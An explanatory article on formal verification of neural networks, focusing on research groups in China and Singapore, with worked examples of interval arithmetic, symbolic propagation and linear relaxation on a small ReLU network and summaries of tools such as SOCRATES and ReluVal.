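# Neural network verification research in China and Singapore

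## The question a neural network verifier answers

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the speeds and headings of two aircraft, into another list of numbers that a computer uses to make a decision. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every resulting number. Training fits the weights to examples, but does not guarantee how the network will behave on other inputs. A change too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier choose the wrong class.

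Formal methods, the mathematical techniques used to prove programs and circuits correct, offer a remedy because a neural network is also a precise sequence of instructions. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Beijing, Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Singapore, traces the two main lines of work. In 2017, two teams independently released Reluplex and Planet, solvers that use logic and arithmetic to search for a violation. A year later, AI² applied abstract interpretation, a way of analysing programs, to neural networks. Most later verifiers draw on one or both of these ideas.

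### Inputs, outputs and properties

A neural network verifier takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs P, and must determine whether f(x) lies in P for every x in X. Any input in X whose output falls outside P is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property.

A verifier can only check a property P that someone can write down mathematically. This rules out the property most people would ask for first, that the network classifies correctly. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need the network. Other properties are easier to state, for example that a loan decision stays the same when only the applicant's gender changes, or that a small network chooses the same class as the large one it replaces. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett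 and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other things, that the advisory "clear of conflict" never appears when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

The most studied property is local robustness, which means that no input within a given distance of a chosen input changes the network's decision. Let c be the chosen input, k the class that the network assigns to it and ε the permitted distance. Then X contains every x with |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, and P contains every output in which the score of class k exceeds all the others. For an image, all the pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. The distance is often tiny. One benchmark of small image classifiers in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) sets ε to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness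 scale. A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the difficulty already shows in a network with two inputs and two outputs, which Yang and colleagues use as their example. Its activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. In matrix form the network is y = ReLU(Ax + b) with A = (1 −1; 1 1) and b = (0, 2.5), or, line by line:

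y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the property is y₂ > y₁. This is a small local robustness problem. At the centre (0, 0) the outputs are 0 and 2.5, so the network predicts class 2, and the property requires it to predict class 2 everywhere within distance 1 of that point.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2], and after the ReLU y₁ lies in [0, 2]. The sum x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 lies in [0.5, 4.5]. The ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it is entirely positive, so y₂ lies in it too. The smallest value these ranges allow for y₂ − y₁ is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. This is negative, so the calculation does not rule out that some input violates the property.

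The property holds for every input, with some margin. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y₁ = x₁ − x₂, and y₂ − y₁ simplifies to 2x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5. If x₁ < x₂, then y₁ = 0 and the difference is x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, reached at every point where x₂ = −1.

Interval arithmetic fails to prove the property because it bounds each output separately, even though both depend on the same two inputs. The bound of −1.5 combines y₁ = 2 with y₂ = 0.5, which cannot occur together because y₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, −1) and y₂ falls to 0.5 only at (−1, −1).

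### Sound, complete, or both

The box [0, 2] × [0.5, 4.5] is an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all the true outputs. It also contains points the network never produces, such as (2, 0.5). A property proved for the whole box therefore holds for the true outputs, but a failure on the box may be a false alarm.

Abstract interpretation turns this into a general method. It runs a program or network on simple descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure for networks. The user first chooses a kind of description, such as boxes or more general polyhedra, and encloses X in a description of that kind. Each layer then needs a rule that turns a description of its inputs into one that covers all its outputs. If every rule does this, the last description contains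 f(X), and if that description lies inside P, the network satisfies the property. The network can also satisfy the property when the last description does not lie inside P, as the small network shows. Finer descriptions take more computation. General polyhedra represent linear dependences between neurons, but the time and memory they need can grow exponentially at the ReLUs. Much work has therefore gone into descriptions that need an intermediate amount of computation, above all linear relaxation, which encloses each activation between two linear functions.

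A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved does hold, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. On the small network it can only return "unknown", and a user cannot tell from that whether the network violates the property or the method is too imprecise to prove it. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) covers only sound methods, both complete and incomplete. This matches the field's priorities, since a false proof can put an unsafe network into service, while a missing answer means some extra work for the user.

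### What an exact answer costs

Methods that aim to be both sound and complete have to handle the ReLU exactly. A ReLU takes an input z and gives an output y, where either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. Each case is linear, and computers can easily solve problems that have only linear constraints, but the choice between the two cases makes verification require much more computation.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) lists the main approaches. The first uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied together. The constraints are the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the negated property, here y₂ ≤ y₁. If they cannot all be satisfied, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Otherwise, the solver's solution is a counterexample.

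Mixed-integer programming, the second route, optimises a linear expression under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the first neuron of the small network, the method adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂, y₁ ≤ 2a and y₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y₁ = x₁ − x₂, and a = 0 forces y₁ = 0. Minimising y₂ − y₁ then gives exactly 0.5. This exact method still relies on the interval method, which needs less computation, because the two 2s in the constraints come from the interval bounds on x₁ − x₂.

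Branch and bound splits a verification problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again only the cases not yet settled. The hand argument above, with one case for x₁ ≥ x₂ and one for x₁ < x₂, was a branch and bound with a single split. In practice, a verifier may use several of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, as combining fast linear bounds with branch and bound, and adding mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

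The second neuron in the example needed no split because its incoming value is positive over the whole input set. A neuron is called stable if its incoming value keeps the same sign over the whole set, so that it acts as a linear function there. Each unstable neuron may double the number of cases. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, and in the worst case, naively splitting on every one would produce 2³⁰⁰ sub-problems, a 91-digit number. Reluplex avoided most of them by temporarily allowing violations of ReLU constraints during the search and splitting only on the constraints it had to correct repeatedly.

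There is good reason to expect that no algorithm will be fast on every verification problem. Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every instance of any NP-complete problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) closed gaps in their proof. The problem in that paper is to decide whether some permitted input leads to a specified output, which is the search for a counterexample when the specified outputs are the bad ones.

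The hardness half of the argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses, a standard hard problem. One can build a network with an input for each variable and small groups of ReLUs that compute "or" and "not", so that the output counts the satisfied clauses. Whoever can decide whether the output reaches the full count has solved the puzzle. The delicate point is that a network accepts any number between 0 and 1, whereas the puzzle allows only the two ends. In the 2017 proof the neurons meant to exclude the values in between excluded nothing. Sälzer and Lange put in their place the function max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. (Katz and colleagues made a repair of their own in an extended version.)

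The problem stays hard for networks with a single layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time once the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a verifier can then try every combination of cases. The difficulty therefore comes from the unstable neurons. Many verifiers start by computing tight bounds because each neuron they can show to be stable means one fewer split. The complexity result applies to ReLU networks computing with real numbers. For networks that store small integers, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the property refers to individual bits, according to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023). Most theorists believe this is harder.

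The worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify, and verifiers now attempt far larger networks than they did in 2017. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list range from networks with a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. A listed benchmark has not necessarily been solved, however, and a tool that runs out of time on a problem scores nothing for it.

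### Why testing cannot replace proof

Running a network on many inputs takes little compute and works for networks of any size. One reason to seek a proof is that tests can't cover every permitted input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so testing every combination of their highest and lowest permitted values would take 2³⁰⁷² runs and could still miss a failure at values in between.

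Adversarial attacks are a better test because they follow the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, but they can still miss counterexamples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points but classify the inputs around them correctly. They then attacked each network with a standard gradient method, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed. In one network, where inputs could move by up to 0.5 in each coordinate, the planted points lay on average about 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified input. The experiment shows that a network can withstand a heavy attack and still violate the property, but not how common such counterexamples are in ordinary networks, because these were planted deliberately.

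In the same experiment, three well-established verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) each wrongly certified some networks with a planted counterexample. For the first two, the cause was a shared software library that assumed the window in an average-pooling layer always moves by its own width. Its developers have since corrected the error. A verifier's algorithm can be proven sound while the program that implements it has bugs. A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed network because of rounding, since many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network computes with a limited number of digits. A proof therefore depends on conditions about the verifier and the arithmetic, but one can check them once for all inputs in X.

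Researchers at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and at universities in China and Singapore have worked on this problem since the late 2010s. Their ideas have to be judged by what they add to the trade-off between precision and computation that the small network illustrates, including which properties became provable, on networks of what size, and whether the methods remained sound. The judgement also depends on how much these groups owe to program analysis, the source of both abstract interpretation and symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions under which each path is taken. It depends too on how far they tested their tools in VNN-COMP, and on whether they built on verifiers from Europe, the United States and Israel, competed with them, or did both.

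## The groups and the program-analysis traditions they came from

Most researchers in China and Singapore who verify neural networks worked on ordinary software first. They turned to neural networks between about 2018 and 2021 and kept using the methods they already knew, which differed between groups.

### The people and their earlier work

The Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (ISCAS) in Beijing and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha entered the field together with a 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues, which applies abstract interpretation to networks. Two of its authors are from ISCAS, two are from NUDT, including Liqian Chen, and one is from Liverpool University. Lijun Zhang co-wrote the journal paper that followed in 2021, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. Zhang came from model checking, in which a program explores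 every state a system can reach. The University of Oxford's profile *Lijun Zhang* includes a 2008 paper on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement for systems that behave randomly. This method starts from a simplified model and adds detail whenever the simplification causes a false alarm. In 2020 Zhang co-wrote the paper on spurious regions, which applies the same idea to networks.

Fu Song is also at ISCAS, according to his Researchr profile for a software engineering conference in July 2027. He worked at East China Normal University from 2013 to 2016 and at ShanghaiTech University from 2016 to 2023, according to his homepage. His early tools checked programs modelled as pushdown systems, in which a stack tracks the procedure calls that have not yet returned. They include PuMoC (2012), a model checker for sequential programs, and POMMADE (2013), a malware detector. In 2018 and 2019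 he verified protections against side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from signals such as a chip's power consumption, and measured how strong those protections were. His first paper on neural networks, written with Wanwei Liu and Ji Wang of NUDT, appeared in 2020. Most of his later tools handle quantized networks.

Min Zhang joined East China Normal University in Shanghai in 2014 and became a full professor there in 2021, according to his homepage. He had worked with Maude and CafeOBJ, languages that describe a system by equations and rewriting rules, and had used SMT solvers to analyse timing constraints in embedded systems. One of his tools, KupC (2019), verifies updates to running C programs. His first papers on neural networks date from 2021. One of them, with his master's student Yiting Wu, tightens the linear approximations used to verify convolutional networks.

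The Chinese researchers knew one another before they took up neural networks. Song and Min Zhang wrote about timing constraints in 2019 and about neural networks in 2021. Song also lists two surveys in the China Computer Federation's progress reports, one on formal methods (2018) and one on the formal verification of AI systems (2020). Eight of the AI survey's 18 authors had also worked on the earlier one, including Lijun Zhang, Liqian Chen, Min Zhang and Song.

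In Singapore, Jun Sun's group at Singapore Management University built SOCRATES, a platform for analysing neural networks, in 2020. Sun's curriculum vitae (2025) lists model checking of real-time systems alongside papers on neural networks. At the National University of Singapore, Prateek Saxena and Abhik Roychoudhury came from symbolic execution, and their 2018 paper on networks used it in an unusual way, described below. Researchers in the two countries also work together, as in a 2025 preprint, listed on dblp, by Song, Jun Sun, Jin Song Dong and others on verifying quantized networks against attackers who flip stored bits.

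### Is a network a program?

These researchers could reuse their methods because a ReLU is in effect an if-statement that tests the sign of its incoming value. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Gopinath, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin translated a trained ReLU network into an ordinary program with the same outputs. Each neuron becomes a few lines of code that add up the weighted inputs and then branch. The branches an input takes, one at each neuron, form its path through the program. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ paths, and on any one path the output is a linear function of the input. Program analysts have long had methods for code with many paths, and these should work on networks too.

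The argument's first step, the translation, is exact for ReLUs and also works for max pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. It does not help with sigmoid or tanh, which are smooth and have no branches.

The number of paths can be well below the upper limit of 2ⁿ. The small network in the previous section has two ReLUs but only two possible paths, because its second neuron is always active. Having few inputs also limits the number of paths. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches branches along a straight line, and a hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so a hundred such neurons allow at most that many paths, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. If the network has at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons, however, every combination can occur. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so this limit hardly helps for image classifiers.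 The number of paths then stays manageable only if the input set is so small that most neurons are stable.

The hardest part of analysing ordinary code is usually a loop that may run any number of times, because the analyst has to find an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. Feedforward networks are easier in this respect. They do a fixed number of operations, so an analysis can go through the layers just once. Recurrent networks apply the same layer to each element of a sequence, so they raise the same problem as loops unless the sequence length is fixed. Researchers at NUDT, ShanghaiTech and ISCAS address recurrent networks in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

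Program analysts' existing ways of describing sets transfer less well. Octagons, for example, record limits on sums and differences of two variables, such as x − y ≤ 3, but a neuron in a fully connected layer adds up all the outputs of the layer before it. Even y₁ = x₁ − x₂ in the small network involves three variables, one more than an octagon constraint allows. Octagons also need a lot of memory, with up to 2n² constraints for n variables, or about 1.2 million for the 784 pixels of a digit. Yang and colleagues' main objection is imprecision, because octagons and similar descriptions cannot express a network's linear steps exactly. General polyhedra can, but they need too much computation for large networks.

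The method of abstract interpretation therefore carries over to networks, but researchers had to design new descriptions for it. They still had far to go to match its use on aircraft software, where it already works on large programs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) takes that software as its standard and finds that machine learning raises new difficulties in soundness, precision and scale.

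### Symbolic execution of a network

Symbolic execution of the small network starts with symbols s₁ and s₂ for the two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The run splits at the first neuron, where y₁ = s₁ − s₂ if s₁ − s₂ > 0, and y₁ = 0 otherwise. At the second neuron, s₁ + s₂ + 2.5 is always positive, so a solver discards the other branch, leaving two paths with y₂ = s₁ + s₂ + 2.5 on both. To check the property y₂ > y₁, the solver looks on each path for an input with y₂ ≤ y₁. This requires s₂ ≤ −1.25 on the path with s₁ > s₂, and s₁ + s₂ ≤ −2.5 on the other. Neither is possible for inputs between −1 and 1, so the property holds.

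Symbolic execution is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it covers every path and the solver is exact. The main difficulty is the number of paths, a problem called path explosion. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and four layers of ten neurons. The first three layers have 30 ReLUs, enough for about a billion paths, so they followed only the path taken by a given image. Even on that one path, a condition with a single unknown pixel could be hard for an SMT solver to solve.

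Their tool, DeepCheck, avoids most of this work. Along the path a given image takes, each output is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights show which pixels matter most to the decision. DeepCheck then makes one pixel symbolic, keeps the others fixed, and uses the solver to find a value that leaves the path unchanged but gives a different class. In one image of a 3, only one pixel could change the classification to an 8 on its own. That pixel ranked 21st in importance, whereas a search from the top left corner would have reached it on the 346th attempt. The researchers also tried all 741 pairs of the 39 most important pixels and found 93 that changed the class.

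DeepCheck can show that a network fails but cannot prove that it is robust. If it finds no failure, one may still exist on another path or require changes to more pixels. Concolic testing, which alternates between running a program on actual inputs and analysing the path of each run symbolically to find the next input, has the same limit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes its use in generating tests for networks.

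The group at the National University of Singapore used neural networks to help symbolic execution analyse ordinary programs, rather than using symbolic execution to analyse networks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Execution*, Shen, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to imitate a part of a program that was too complicated to express as formulas, and built a solver for constraints that combine formulas with the network. Their tool constructed buffer-overflow exploits for 13 of the 14 programs they tried. The work belongs to program analysis, but the solver's task is much like a verifier's search for a counterexample, since both look for an input for which a network's output meets a condition. Because the network only imitates the code, a solution has to be tried on the real program.

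### Merging paths or keeping them apart

For verification itself, the Chinese groups mostly chose other methods. ISCAS and NUDT avoided path explosion by merging paths. They used abstract interpretation, which also analyses both branches of an if-statement but then joins the results into a single description that covers both. Yang and colleagues treat every ReLU this way, so the number of steps grows with the number of neurons and not with the number of paths. Joining makes the analysis less precise. In the small network, it loses the fact that y₁ is zero exactly when x₁ ≤ x₂. The same paper adds symbolic propagation, which recovers part of the lost information but, despite its name, does not follow separate paths.

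Song and his colleagues at NUDT handled the cases separately. In *Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (2020), Liu, Song and colleagues convert the constraints of a ReLU network into a set of ordinary linear systems, much like listing paths. They write properties in a logic called ReTL, which adds terms for the numbers inside a network to linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing how programs behave over time. They prove that a large class of ReTL formulas, including local robustness, can be decided using memory at most exponential in the number of hidden neurons. This guarantee is theoretical, and their program is a prototype. Song's later tools use integer programming and decision diagrams, which store logical functions compactly. Min Zhang's group has used both linear approximations and SMT solvers.

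Liu, Song and their co-authors also had a practical reason for a new logic. They argue that people make more mistakes when they write properties directly as equations and inequalities. A similar concern motivated SOCRATES.

### SOCRATES

*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) was an attempt to give network analysis the kind of common tools that software analysts already had. At the time, each verifier had its own file format and usually checked one kind of property. For example, Reluplex needed a text file of weights, while DeepPoly, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, also needed a list of layer types. These differences made the tools hard to compare or combine. SOCRATES has one format for networks, one language for properties, interchangeable analysis engines and a collection of 12,347 tasks.

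The property language follows the way programmers specify code. In Hoare logic, a 1969 system for reasoning about programs, a precondition is what must hold before a piece of code runs and a postcondition is what must hold afterwards. A SOCRATES property has the form "for all inputs, if the precondition holds, then so does the postcondition". For local robustness, the precondition is the distance limit and the postcondition is that the class is unchanged. A property may also refer to two inputs at once, as in global robustness, where any two similar inputs must get the same label, and fairness between people who differ only in, say, gender. The language cannot refer to a network's hidden neurons.

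Three of the five engines try to prove properties: DeepPoly, a version of DeepPoly with abstraction refinement, and the method from the paper on spurious regions. Pham and colleagues added two engines that accept every network and property in the platform. One looks for counterexamples by turning the negated property into a number that is zero when an input violates the property and positive otherwise. For a condition a ≥ b, the number is max(0, b − a). The engine adds the numbers for conditions joined by "and", multiplies those joined by "or", and uses a standard optimiser to minimise the result.

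The other engine uses statistical model checking, a technique for systems too complex to analyse exhaustively. It draws random inputs that meet the precondition and counts how many satisfy the postcondition. After each input, it checks whether there is enough evidence that the share exceeds a chosen threshold. On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, it concluded from 300 samples, in less than a second, that a property held for at least 95.5 per cent of inputs. The counterexample engine then found a violation, also in less than a second. Pham and colleagues point out that accepting the statistical hypothesis does not verify the property. Across 36 such networks, the optimiser found violations in 28, while the statistical test accepted the property for all 36 at a threshold of 95 per cent and for 14 at 99 per cent.

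The researchers ran both new engines on 2,494 tasks. The optimiser found counterexamples for 1,002 of them according to the results table, though the text gives 992. Many of these tasks were easy to refute. The robustness tasks allowed every pixel to change by 0.1, about 25 steps on the usual brightness scale, and the optimiser refuted 281 of the 283 tasks on small colour photographs. One of the fairness counterexamples is doubtful. For a network that predicts income, the engine changed the code for a person's age from 4 to 2.8769. All the other entries are whole numbers, but the precondition did not require the new age to be a whole number, so the result may not describe a possible person.

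Pham and colleagues compared SOCRATES with eight other tools and reported that only SOCRATES supported all the types of network and property they considered. This is true of the platform as a whole, but the two engines with the widest coverage cannot produce proofs. Users who needed a proof still depended on DeepPoly and related methods, which work on fewer types of network and property.

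## Symbolic propagation of input expressions through a network

In their 2019 paper on symbolic propagation, Yang and colleagues made interval arithmetic more precise by keeping a formula for each neuron as well as a range. They expected this to work partly because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a chain of linear steps reduces to one linear expression. The inputs in a local robustness problem also vary so little that many ReLUs are stable, which makes them linear too.

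### How the method works

The method gives each input a symbol and then works forwards through the layers. At each neuron it writes out the weighted sum of the incoming values, replaces every earlier neuron with its own expression, and collects the terms. The result is a linear expression in the symbols. What happens next depends on the range of that expression over the input set:

- If the expression is never negative, the neuron is stable and passes the expression on unchanged.
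- If the expression is never positive, the neuron is also stable, and its output is 0.
- If the expression can take either sign, the neuron is unstable and no single linear expression describes its output. The method then introduces a fresh symbol for the output and records only that it lies between 0 and the upper limit of the incoming value.

Later layers treat a fresh symbol like another input. A similar rule applies to a max-pooling neuron, which takes the expression of one incoming value if that value always exceeds the others and otherwise gets a fresh symbol.

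An abstract domain, a kind of description such as boxes, supplies the ranges. The method also adds the equation of each stably active neuron to the description, which may narrow the ranges and so reveal more stable neurons in later layers.

The function ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1), with x between −1 and 1, is a best case for symbolic propagation. Interval arithmetic bounds the first ReLU by [1, 3] and the second by [0, 2], so it bounds the difference by [−1, 3]. Both neurons are stable, since x + 2 is at least 1 and x + 1 is at least 0, so symbolic propagation computes the difference as (x + 2) − (x + 1), which is 1 for every x.

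On the small network from the first section, symbolic propagation gives the same lower bound on y₂ − y₁ as intervals. The second neuron is stable and outputs x₁ + x₂ + 2.5. The first receives x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2, so its output becomes a fresh symbol s between 0 and 2. The difference y₂ − y₁ is then x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − s, and its smallest value is −1 − 1 + 2.5 − 2 = −1.5. Replacing y₁ with s loses the fact that y₁ can be large only when x₁ − x₂ is large.

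### Enclosing the ReLU between two lines

Linear relaxation keeps part of that information. If the incoming value z of an unstable neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It also never falls below the line az, for any slope a from 0 to 1.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a verifier that uses such lines. CROWN chooses the slopes separately for each neuron, whereas an earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. This let CROWN prove robustness over distances up to 26 per cent larger. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, and it also handles curved activation functions. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh,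 Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a verifier developed at ETH Zurich. DeepPoly uses the same kind of enclosure to form an abstract domain that combines polyhedra with intervals.

CROWN computes a lower bound on a network's output by working backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with its lower bounding line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and its upper bounding line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear expression is easy to minimize over a box, because each input is at one end of its range at the minimum.

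In the small network, y₁ has a negative coefficient in y₂ − y₁, so the upper line applies. With l = −2 and u = 2 the line is (z + 2)/2, which gives y₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Therefore

y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 1.5

The right-hand side is smallest at (−1, −1), where it equals −0.5. This is better than −1.5 but still negative, so the property remains unproved. At (−1, −1) the incoming value is 0 and the ReLU returns 0, but the upper line equals 1. This error of 1 is the difference between the bound and the true minimum of 0.5.

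### Comparison with ReluVal, CROWN and DeepPoly

Yang and colleagues extended the symbolic intervals of ReluVal rather than starting from CROWN or DeepPoly. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) had published ReluVal, a verifier from Columbia University, the year before in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. ReluVal gives each neuron a lower and an upper expression in the network's inputs, and Liu and colleagues note that these expressions range over the whole input box. When the sign of a neuron's incoming value is uncertain, ReluVal replaces the expressions with plain numbers.

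| Method | Date | What it keeps for an unstable neuron | Lower bound on y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | April 2018 | two numbers | −1.5 before splitting |
| CROWN | November 2018 | two lines | −0.5 |
| DeepPoly | January 2019 | two lines | −0.5 |
| Symbolic propagation | February 2019 | a fresh symbol with a range | −1.5 |

ReluVal and symbolic propagation give the same result on the small network, but they would differ if it had one more layer. Suppose this layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(y₁ + 2) and ReLU(y₁ + 1), and the network outputs their difference. Symbolic propagation represents y₁ by the fresh symbol s, so the difference is (s + 2) − (s + 1) = 1. ReluVal keeps only the range [0, 2] for y₁, so it bounds the two neurons by [2, 4] and [1, 3] and their difference by [−1, 3]. A fresh symbol therefore preserves the relation between later neurons, even though it loses their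 link to the inputs.

ReluVal makes up for its imprecision by cutting the input set into smaller boxes and analysing each separately. Six cuts, each halving x₁ or x₂, are enough to prove the property of the small network. Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, mainly on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. Cutting the input set is much less promising for an image with hundreds of pixels.

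The upper line of a linear relaxation is always at least as tight as a fresh symbol's constant upper bound u. Its lower line can be looser than the fresh symbol's lower bound of zero, because a line with a positive slope falls below zero when z is negative.

### How it compares with zonotopes

The more precise domain in AI², the zonotope, writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, so it can record that two neurons vary together. Yang and colleagues proved that on fully connected ReLU networks with a box of inputs, boxes with symbolic propagation are at least as precise as zonotopes without it, and that zonotopes are no more precise than boxes when both use it. Someone verifying such a network can therefore use boxes, which need less time and memory.

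For max pooling, however, zonotopes can give tighter bounds than boxes with symbolic propagation. If x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂, with both noise terms between −1 and 1, the larger of the two values is 2 + ε₁ + |ε₂|, which lies in [1, 4]. Zonotopes give this range, while boxes with symbolic propagation give the wider range [0, 4].

The proof of the first result assumes that the zonotope encloses an unstable neuron's output in a constant interval, as the fresh symbol does. A zonotope can instead enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1. On the small network this gives a bound of −0.5, which is better than the one from symbolic propagation. The theorem therefore shows that symbolic propagation improves on the zonotope rules the group had reimplemented from AI², but not on every zonotope analysis.

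### The 2019 experiments

The group tested the method on seven fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, with 60 to 1,800 hidden neurons, and two convolutional ones, with 12,412 and 89,572. They ran boxes and two implementations of zonotopes, each with and without symbolic propagation, and used the bounds from Planet as a reference. The table gives the width of the output ranges as a share of the width that plain boxes produce, averaged over three images and six tolerances, so smaller is better.

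| Hidden neurons | Better of the two zonotopes | Boxes with symbolic propagation | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28.0% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| 600 | 35.3% | 3.3% | 0.15% |
| 1,800 | 41.6% | 5.5% | over an hour |
| 12,412 (convolutional) | 24.1% | 21.8% | over 8 hours |
| 89,572 (convolutional) | out of memory | 1.1% | over 8 hours |

On the network with 12,412 neurons, which has max-pooling layers, zonotopes with symbolic propagation reached 7.6 per cent, as the theory predicts. In a test with a larger sample of 1,000 images, but only on the smallest network, symbolic propagation averaged 11.0 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for zonotopes and 7.1 per cent for Planet.

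The ranges behind these percentages can be very wide, because plain boxes do so badly on deep networks. For one output of the 1,800-neuron network at the largest tolerance, the February 2019 preprint by Yang and colleagues gives a range of about −207,000 to 231,000 with plain boxes and about −71,000 to 79,000 with symbolic propagation, both too wide to help prove anything.

Smaller tolerances did lead to proofs. The property was a form of local robustness in which only pixels with a brightness of at least 1 − δ may change, and only by becoming brighter. Robustness at δ = 0.3 is therefore a much weaker requirement than robustness when every pixel may change by 0.3. For one test image and the 1,800-neuron network, neither boxes nor zonotopes alone proved robustness even at δ = 0.1, the smallest tolerance. Boxes with symbolic propagation proved it up to 0.3, and did the same on the largest convolutional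 network, where boxes alone again proved nothing. On the 600-neuron network, however, Planet proved robustness up to 0.6, while symbolic propagation proved it only up to 0.4.

Yang and colleagues report that adding symbolic propagation less than doubled the analysis time in most cases. This holds for zonotopes, but for boxes the added time grew with the size of the network. It raised the time from 112 to 643 seconds on the 1,800-neuron network, and from 11 hours to about 29 on the largest one. On the 600-neuron network, Planet took 1,297 seconds and symbolic propagation took 90.

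Symbolic propagation loses much of its advantage at large tolerances, where most neurons receive fresh symbols. For one image and the 1,800-neuron network, it identified 1,773 neurons as stable at δ = 0.1 but only 263 at δ = 0.6. The paper mentions DeepPoly but does not test it, so the experiments do not show how the method compares with linear relaxation.

### Giving the bounds to Reluplex

The group also used its bounds to speed up Reluplex, which then splits on fewer neurons and can still give an exact answer. It tested this on one aircraft collision-avoidance network, with five input points and five tolerances for each. Computing the bounds took less than a second per problem, and the total time for the 25 problems fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours.

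Two hard problems out of the 25 accounted for two-thirds of the time saved. Two easy problems took six and two seconds longer. On another problem, Reluplex reported a counterexample when run alone, but reported that none existed when given the added bounds. The group suspected that a rounding error caused the conflict.

Yang and colleagues criticised Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock as unsound because these tools relied on solvers that use floating-point numbers. They argued that their own method is sound because it always over-approximates, but that argument assumes exact arithmetic, and the coefficients of symbolic expressions can be rounded too. The preprint also called ReluVal's symbolic intervals unsound, but the discussion it referred to covers only the other three tools, and the published version dropped the claim.

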